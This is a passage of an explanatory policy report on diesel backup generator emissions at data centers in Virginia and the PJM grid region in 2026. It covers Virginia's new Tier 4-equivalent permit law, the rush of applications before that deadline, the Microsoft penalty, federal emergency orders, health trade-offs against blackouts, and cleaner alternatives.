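John McAuliff, a Democrat who won a seat in the House of Delegates in November 2025 after campaigning for more oversight of data centers, tried to close the gap. "Right now, there's no one telling you," he told Inside Climate News, referring to the possibility that every diesel generator in Ashburn might be on. The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 507* (2026), as he introduced it in January, contained several requirements:

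- DEQ would notify property owners within a quarter of a mile if generators ran continuously for more than four hours.
- Data centers would send DEQ monitoring reports every month, and DEQ would publish them.
- DEQ would monitor the air near clusters of 25 or more generators, in any locality with at least 100.
- Generators would have to meet Tier 4, or Tier 2 with a catalyst for NOx, and could run only in emergencies.
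- From July 2027, a site would have to use batteries or other storage for the first two hours of an emergency.

Greg Pirio, who lives 200 yards from a data center, would have been within the notification distance during VA2's 24-hour run. ACC9's neighbors would probably also have qualified for notification if its engines ran for the five or six hours that its permit and PJM's schedule suggest. The half-hour event on 22 July would have been too short to qualify. Under the draft, DEQ was to tell residents after it "has been notified" of a run, but no clause expressly required the data center to notify DEQ.

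Lawmakers removed the notices, the monitoring and the battery requirement. They kept only a rule on emission limits for future permits, and the House passed that version 61 to 34 on 17 February, according to the Virginia Public Access Project's page *HB507* (2026). Lawmakers also reduced related bills to studies, Royal Examiner reported. The governor signed McAuliff's bill on 8 April.

### The standard for new permits

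The law is now in the Code of Virginia's *Permits for data centers; emission limits for certain engine-generator sets* (2026). DEQ may not issue an air permit to a data center that applies on or after 1 July 2026 unless every generator's emission limit is at least as strict as the level a "Tier 4 equivalent" set would achieve. The law defines such a set as one with selective catalytic reduction for NOx, an oxidation catalyst for carbon monoxide, and a filter for soot, or equivalents of these.

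This goes beyond the usual practice in two ways. First, the oxidation catalyst should cut carbon monoxide, which a switch from Tier 2 to Tier 4 might not do because the federal limit for large engines is the same in both tiers. Second, the new limit covers each generator, so the two spares must now meet it too. In 2025, DEQ had been advising data centers to buy Tier 4 engines for the load they needed to carry and cheaper Tier 2 engines for the spares.

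DEQ revised its permit guidance, effective 9 April, to call for the same three controls in applications from the same July date. Applicants can argue against that presumption, whereas the law forbids DEQ to issue a permit without the controls.

The law applies only to new permit applications, and an owner who already has a permit and wants no changes never has to apply again under it. Virginia's thousands of Tier 2 engines, including all those that ran in July, can therefore keep running under their old limits. McAuliff's original bill would have covered every data center generator in use, but amendments exempted existing engines.

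The law is less clear about existing sites that apply to add engines. Virginia DEQ may write one combined permit for the whole site, as it did for Microsoft's Leesburg data center in March 2025. The law refers to "each gen-set" whose limit the permit establishes, which could be read to include old engines relisted in the new permit. DEQ may well apply it only to new or modified engines.

### Nineteen applications before the deadline

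Data centers submitted 19 applications in the spring, in time for the older standards. Oil & Gas Watch's *Data centers raced to beat Virginia's new clean air law* (2026), which obtained the records through a freedom of information request, found that nearly two-thirds arrived in the last two weeks of June. They covered 2.8 gigawatts of generators. Seven were for new campuses and twelve for additions to existing sites or buildings. Amazon was among the applicants, and the largest projects included these:

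- AVAIO Digital applied on 9 April for 280 generators, with a capacity of 840 megawatts, in Appomattox County.
- Google applied on 13 May for 129 generators in Botetourt County, and on 30 June for 21 generators at the first building of a planned campus in Chesterfield County.
- Vantage applied for 187 more generators at VA3, across the road from VA2 in Sterling.

The applicants asked for permission to emit up to 671 US tons of NOx a year, 374 of carbon monoxide and about 40 of particulate matter. Under the new standard, the NOx could have been cut by more than half and the carbon monoxide by 90%. The requested amounts are proposed limits, and a typical site emits a small fraction of its limit.

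No company appears to have publicly explained its timing. Mary Finley-Brook, a University of Richmond professor who leads a coalition that helps communities fight data centers, said the filings showed that the companies "do not intend to be good neighbors". The rush in late June is strong evidence that many companies were trying to avoid the cost of the new equipment. AVAIO is a weaker example because, although it applied the day after the governor signed the law, an application for 280 generators takes more than a day to prepare. Owners of existing sites may also have feared that a later application would bring their old engines under the new standard.

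The article compares the 2.8 gigawatts to nearly all the electricity that Dominion's customers need, but demand in Dominion's zone was about six times as much on the morning of 22 July. It also gives a combined figure of 53 pounds of NOx an hour for Google's Chesterfield generators, which is almost exactly what VA2's permit allows for one untreated engine. If the figure is for a single generator, all 21 could emit about 1,100 pounds (500 kilograms) an hour.

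Under Virginia's rules, these air permits lapse if the companies do not begin construction within 18 months. DEQ grants an extension only if the original pollution controls are still appropriate, which would be hard to show now that the expected controls have changed. Google's other three Chesterfield buildings, which were not in the June application, will have to meet the new standard.

### The Microsoft settlement

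In September 2026 DEQ announced its largest civil penalty against a data center, nearly $2.5 million, for generator use at Microsoft's site in Leesburg. The violations date from 2025, according to CBS News' *Virginia fines a Microsoft data center for emissions violations* (2026), and are unrelated to the July 2026 heat waves or the Energy Department's orders for them.

The substation supplying Microsoft's Leesburg data center failed in the summer of 2025, and the company ran 62 emergency engines for seven days. Perez (2026), in *Microsoft Ordered to Pay $2.5M for Leesburg Data Center Pollution*, dates the failure to July, while environmental activist Erin Brockovich dates it to June in a summary of the settlement. The failure may have been the substation fire in Loudoun that put several data centers on backup power in late June and early July.

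Losing a substation is a clear emergency, and seven days is only 168 hours, well below the state's 500. Microsoft broke its annual limits, which have no exception for emergencies:

| October 2024 to October 2025 | Permit limit | Actual | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOx (US tons) | 94.67 | 102 | 8% |
| Volatile organic compounds (US tons) | 6.86 | 11.6 | 69% |
| Diesel (gallons) | 655,850 | 1.19 million | 81% |

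Microsoft argued in October 2025 that DEQ's emissions figures came from a "worst-case calculation methodology". According to Brockovich, the company later had the exhaust measured, and the results still showed violations.

The table suggests Microsoft was partly right. The permit's limits imply about 0.29 pounds of NOx per gallon of diesel, or around 172 US tons for 1.19 million gallons, but the reported total works out to only 0.17 pounds per gallon. If VA2's engines were equally far below their permit rate in July 2026, the middle estimate for that run would fall from 14 metric tons of NOx to about 8. Because the engines may differ, the lower figure is a reason to treat 14 as high, not a better estimate.

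Only $99,000 of the penalty goes to the state, into a fund for environmental emergencies. Microsoft will spend the other $2.4 million on a monitoring station and air sensors for a DEQ project in Loudoun. The $99,000 comes to about 19 cents per gallon over the fuel limit, and the whole settlement comes to under $5 per gallon. Microsoft did not admit the facts but agreed not to contest the violations, Brockovich writes.

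DEQ's director told Pirio in July 2026 that the agency could not stop the generators at VA2. DEQ can penalize a company afterwards for exceeding an annual limit, but that took more than a year in Microsoft's case. Because the limits apply to 12-month totals, generator use in July 2026 could contribute to a violation that emerges only in 2027, if a site has another long outage before then.

### Maryland and New Jersey

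Two of Virginia's neighbors in PJM's territory have considered data center generators since Virginia first did. One is Maryland, where a 2026 bill would have required the state's environment department to set rules for data centers' backup power. The Maryland General Assembly's *Data Centers* (2026) lists a House hearing on 10 March, and the bill appears to have gone no further.

New Jersey fined a DataOne facility in Vineland $1.1 million in September 2026, after a drone revealed 62 gas generators without permits (Hale, 2026, *New Jersey hits data center with 'record' $1.1m fine*). The violation was more basic than that of Microsoft, which had a permit but exceeded its limits.

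## What residents, environmental groups, industry and officials said about the orders

Supporters of the backup generation orders argued that a few hours of diesel exhaust are better than a blackout in extreme heat. They are probably right about a single evening, but the case is weaker if such evenings become routine. A plan that PJM proposed in July could have put new data centers on their generators earlier in an emergency, and for longer. Federal regulators rejected most of the plan in October.

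### The argument for using idle generators

Even before the 2026 emergencies, Wright wanted to use data centers' generators. In December 2025 he complained of "35 gigawatts of backup generators that are just sitting there today", according to *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators* (Wittenberg, 2026). He was dismissive about the pollution, saying, "Emissions rules or whatever … people, come on."

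In July the Department of Energy said that unused backup power could help prevent blackouts, and that outages cost Americans $44 billion a year. That figure is a poor measure of what the orders could save, because most US outages come from damage to local lines, and data center generators can't prevent those outages.

PJM made a narrower claim in January, when its spokesperson Jeffrey Shields told Inside Climate News that using the generators would be "a last resort specifically to avoid outages for residential customers". If the grid runs short, some customers have to give up grid power, and a data center with backup generators and stored fuel can keep running without it, which most homes can't do.

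Aaron Tinjum of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told Wittenberg and Storrow that data centers in the region would use backup power "if directed and where appropriate". Ari Peskoe, who directs Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative, told Hoplamazian that the orders were "probably a win-win". Data centers might have to pay to run their engines, but they would help avoid an outage and the bad publicity that would follow.

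EPA also cited health in its statement on the spring and summer orders, describing their purpose as preventing power cuts "which could lead to adverse public health and safety impacts". The statement includes no estimate of the harm from the exhaust.

### Comparing the exhaust with a blackout

Blackouts in hot weather kill people. In August 2003, New York City lost power for up to 29 hours. In *Lights Out*, Anderson and Bell (2012) estimated that about 90 more people died than normal, an increase of 28%. Deaths from both accidents and disease rose. In 2023, a team led by Brian Stone of Georgia Tech modeled blackouts lasting several days during heat waves in Atlanta, Detroit and Phoenix, and found they would more than double heat deaths.

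PJM was facing something smaller on 2 July. If it had run short, it would first have cut off some customers in a controlled way. A rough comparison for one gigawatt over the 2.8 hours of that evening's first warning looks like this:

- **Generators:** Tier 2 engines would have emitted about 18 metric tons of NOx and hydrocarbons. At the rates in the annual health studies, that corresponds to roughly 0.1 to 0.3 premature deaths.
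- **Blackout:** A gigawatt supplies about 250,000 homes if each uses 4 kilowatts with the air conditioning on, or some 625,000 people. New York had around half a death for each hour that a million people were without power. At that rate, the outage would have caused about one death.

By these estimates, running the generators did less harm than an outage would have, though the difference is smaller than claims about saving lives suggest. Both estimates are very uncertain. A short outage may be less deadly per hour than a long one, because homes take time to heat up, but 2 July was hotter than the day of the New York blackout. The exhaust estimate leaves out the immediate effects on people with asthma who live beside the generators.

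The best argument for the orders is the risk of a voltage collapse in the Washington area, where the incoming power lines were close to their limits. A collapse could have cut power to millions of people for many hours, which would have been much worse than a few hours of diesel exhaust.

But the comparison assumes that a blackout would otherwise have happened. If PJM ran the same generators on ten evenings to prevent one short blackout, the exhaust would cause one to three deaths, while the blackout would have caused about one. The requirement that PJM be at or near a level 3 alert therefore matters for health as well as legally.

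Backup generators did run in Florida in February, but the Energy Department has published too little about those runs to show whether they prevented a blackout.

### Objections from neighbors

Just before the July heat wave, Elena Schlossberg, an activist whose group opposes data centers in Prince William County, complained that residents faced either blackouts or fumes. "Nothing says life, liberty and the pursuit of happiness like breathing in diesel fumes," she told Wittenberg and Storrow. She later criticized the smoke at ACC9. The county has 33 data centers, with 31 more on the way.

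Calling the generators a last resort does not fully answer her point, because customers across the region benefit when data centers stop drawing power from the grid, while the people next door breathe most of the fresh exhaust. The orders did nothing to reduce this disparity. They did not favor cleaner engines or require notice to neighbors.

In January, Ann Bennett of the Sierra Club's Virginia chapter worried that generators would run "twenty-four seven as primary power or de facto primary". She said the state had about 10,000 generators, about 2,000 of them non-emergency. Shields replied that PJM had not asked any data center to switch to generators and did not expect to.

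Bennett's fear about the orders seems exaggerated. They set no limit on hours, but they apply only in conditions that rarely last more than an evening. The 2,000 non-emergency engines she cites are a better reason for concern, because their owners may run them without any order. A report published by the Breathe Project, a Pennsylvania clean air coalition, similarly says that federal and state policies encourage the use of diesel generators for demand response and that the industry markets them for non-emergency use. The use of generators at ACC9 on 3 July is an example of demand response.

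### Repeated orders in place of new supply

The Center for Progressive Reform, a research and advocacy group, objected while PJM's June request was still pending. Its *PJM Emergency Energy Generation Order Request for Eastern U.S. Heatwave* (2026) argues that emergency diesel is likely to "become a norm" because data centers are growing faster than the power supply. It cites projections of 65 gigawatts of new demand in PJM's territory over the next decade, mostly from data centers. It also cites PJM's first failure to secure enough capacity to meet its reliability target, which occurred in December 2025.

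The group also points out that Maryland does not put backup generators through the fuller permit review that a power plant gets, partly because it expects them to run rarely. That reason no longer holds if the state's grid comes to depend on the generators.

The earlier orders only gave PJM permission to direct generators to run, but the article describes them as if generators had been "directed to run". Its prediction about the orders themselves has been correct so far, since Wright signed nine for PJM between January and October. PJM has not reported using any of them.

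Wright also says the grid is short of power, but he blames the Biden administration's "energy subtraction policies". PJM's forecasts suggest that the main cause is rising demand. PJM expects data centers to account for 30 of the 32 gigawatts of growth between 2024 and 2030, according to the American Public Power Association. These figures don't show whether it is better to keep old plants open or build new ones. Junbo Zhao, who studies power systems at Dartmouth, told Hoplamazian that backup generators are not a long-term solution. He wants more generation, technology that relieves congested lines, and closer coordination between data centers and grid operators.

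### The Environmental Protection Network's report

The Environmental Protection Network, a group of former EPA staff, made the broadest criticism on 10 September. In announcing its report, *AI Data Center Boom Poses Growing Health Risks* (2026), the group counted at least 30 federal actions since January 2025 that it says increase the health risks from data centers. Seventeen explicitly mention AI or data centers. The other 13 affect how data centers get power, which pollution rules apply, or how agencies approve projects or enforce the law.

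The list includes keeping fossil fuel plants open longer, weakening or reconsidering limits on soot and mercury, and letting projects advance before agencies have settled their pollution requirements. It also includes policies that make certain diesel generators easier to operate, according to Business Report's *Former EPA officials warn of health risks from US data center surge*. The network estimates that staff cuts have affected about a quarter of EPA's workforce, which had numbered more than 16,000, according to States Newsroom's *Former EPA officials warn of health risks from data center pollution* (2026).

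The number of actions indicates the direction of policy but not how much pollution the actions add. The network acknowledges this gap and wants EPA to fill it. It found no public analysis of how the 30 actions would change people's health. It relies instead on the national projection by the Riverside and Caltech researchers, who estimate that data center pollution will have health costs of $11.7 billion to $20.9 billion a year by 2028.

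More than 90% of the health impacts in that projection come from power plants that supply data centers. All other sources, including generators, would account for at most about $2 billion a year. The report therefore supports the case against loosening power plant rules more than the case against the backup generation orders, although a national total is a poor guide to air quality near a single site.

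The EPA says on its page for data center developers that cutting "overly burdensome red tape" will speed up construction, keep the grid reliable and hold down electricity rates. Walter Mugdan, who worked at the agency for 48 years, accepts that it can be reasonable to want faster permits, but he objects to a policy of "build first and ask the pollution questions later".

The network wants EPA to restore the safeguards, monitor on-site power and rebuild its enforcement staff. It also proposes a health pledge for data centers, modeled on the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge on electricity bills.

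### PJM's plan to curtail new data centers

PJM's plan would have done more than the emergency orders to make generator use routine. Its name was Interim Resource Adequacy Service, and PJM's *CIFP Framework for Service During Periods of Insufficient Resource Adequacy* (2026) sets out the terms:

- It applied to sites with a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts, and only to demand added after 1 June 2027.
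- A site was exempt if it had paired its demand with enough new capacity, such as a new power plant or new demand response.
- In a shortage, PJM would tell transmission companies how many megawatts to remove, and they would have ten minutes to do it.
- Data centers could reduce their use or, "where permitted to do so", switch to backup power.
- They would receive a credit for each reduction, paid for by the customers who benefited.

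The timing matters most for air quality. Under the 2026 orders, PJM turns to backup generators near the end of its emergency steps, at level 3. PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026) places the new curtailments at level 1, before PJM calls on paid demand response.

On 2 July, PJM first called on demand response at 11:30 a.m. and ended its level 2 alert at 9 p.m. If the plan had been in force and new data centers had stayed off the grid for that whole period, their backup generators would have run for at least nine and a half hours. A gigawatt of Tier 2 generators would emit about 61 metric tons of NOx and hydrocarbons in that time, more than three times as much as during the evening warning.

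Tier 2 engines might not have been allowed to run under PJM's plan, because it did not depend on an Energy Department order. An owner would have needed to show that a curtailment counted as an emergency under both federal and state rules.

The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, supported the plan because it gave data centers a reason to pay for new supply. Lang-Ree (2026) noted in *PJM Set Data Center Rules. Now States Must Protect Ratepayers* that PJM would be 6 gigawatts short of its target from 2027. She urged states to tighten their air rules at the same time, so that curtailed data centers would not turn to dirty generators.

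FERC, the federal energy regulator, rejected most of the plan on 9 October. It found that the plan intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory, according to Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (2026). SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026) quotes the commissioners as writing that federal law leaves retail electricity sales "to the states alone".

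The Troutman Energy Report notes that FERC accepted PJM's definition of a large load and its registry of such loads. Under PJM's proposal, the registry would record how much backup generation each site has and what fuel it uses. No public register provides that count, but PJM planned to publish only aggregate figures.

According to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026), PJM proposed in November to study new data centers and new power plants together in a one-year review, while other grid operators focused on flexible demand and on rules for customers that bring their own supply. Until states set their own curtailment rules, PJM will probably keep asking for emergency orders when extreme heat or cold approaches.

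### The contrast with Texas

Clean energy advocates point to Texas as evidence that a grid can serve data centers in a heat wave without using diesel. On 22 July, demand on the Texas grid reached 91 gigawatts, 5.5 gigawatts above the previous record, and the grid operator, ERCOT, took no emergency actions. Wind, solar and batteries make up 50% of ERCOT's installed capacity, compared with 13% of PJM's. These figures come from an E&E News story summarized in Evergreen Action's *How PJM’s Clean Energy Delays Are Costing Customers Amid Extreme Heat* (2026).

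Evergreen, which campaigns for clean energy, contrasts PJM's price of $2,000 per megawatt-hour near the peak on 2 July with $29 in Texas. An analyst quoted in the same summary puts Texas prices at $100 to $200 for a couple of hours on the hottest days. The gap is large even at those prices, but Evergreen seems to have picked a figure that makes Texas look better.

Batteries and solar panels probably explain much of the difference, but PJM also had 18 gigawatts of plants out of service on 2 July, and the power lines around Washington were full. Batteries near Ashburn could have relieved those lines, though solar panels in Ohio would not have.

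In January, ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, became the first grid operator to receive a backup generation order. A 2025 state law also lets it require large new customers to cut their demand or use backup power in an emergency. Texas regulators commonly allow diesel backup engines to run for up to 10% of the year, according to Inside Climate News' *Data Centers’ Use of Diesel Generators for Backup Power Is Commonplace*. That is about 876 hours, compared with 500 in Virginia.

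### Batteries, postponed computing and cleaner engines

The American Lung Association (2026) favors replacing diesel backup with clean power and storage. The Federation of American Scientists' *Advance AI with Cleaner Air and Healthier Outcomes* suggests federal pilots of low-emission fuels for existing generators, an idea that still needs testing. Batteries, postponed computing and Tier 4 engines are closer to practical use. The table estimates what each would emit on site if data centers had to cut their demand on the grid by one gigawatt, assuming the engines emit at their limits.

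| Method | NOx and hydrocarbons in 2.8 hours (metric tons) | In 9.5 hours (metric tons) |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 2 generators | 18 | 61 |
| Tier 4 generators | 2.4 | 8 |
| Four-hour batteries, then Tier 2 generators | 0 | 35 |
| Postponed computing | 0 | 0 |

Four-hour batteries would have covered all of the 2 July warning, and the Energy Department's orders already let data centers use them. But the batteries would have run out during a full day of curtailment or the 24 hours VA2 went without its turbines, so owners would probably also keep their diesel engines.

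Postponing work avoids the exhaust altogether, but only some computing can wait. In a 2025 test in Phoenix, the startup Emerald AI cut the power use of 256 AI chips by 25% for three hours. The same cut across the 3,800 megawatts of data centers that left Virginia's grid on 22 July would free up 950 megawatts, about as much as the example in the table. Many of those data centers run websites and business software that people expect to respond immediately, so 25% is probably too optimistic for Northern Virginia.

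Tier 4 engines are the surest improvement, because they work for as long as the fuel lasts and Virginia now requires equivalent controls for new permits. Cleaner engines may also run more, since owners can get permission to use them outside emergencies. The extra running would matter most for carbon monoxide, because Tier 4 does not set a stricter limit for it.
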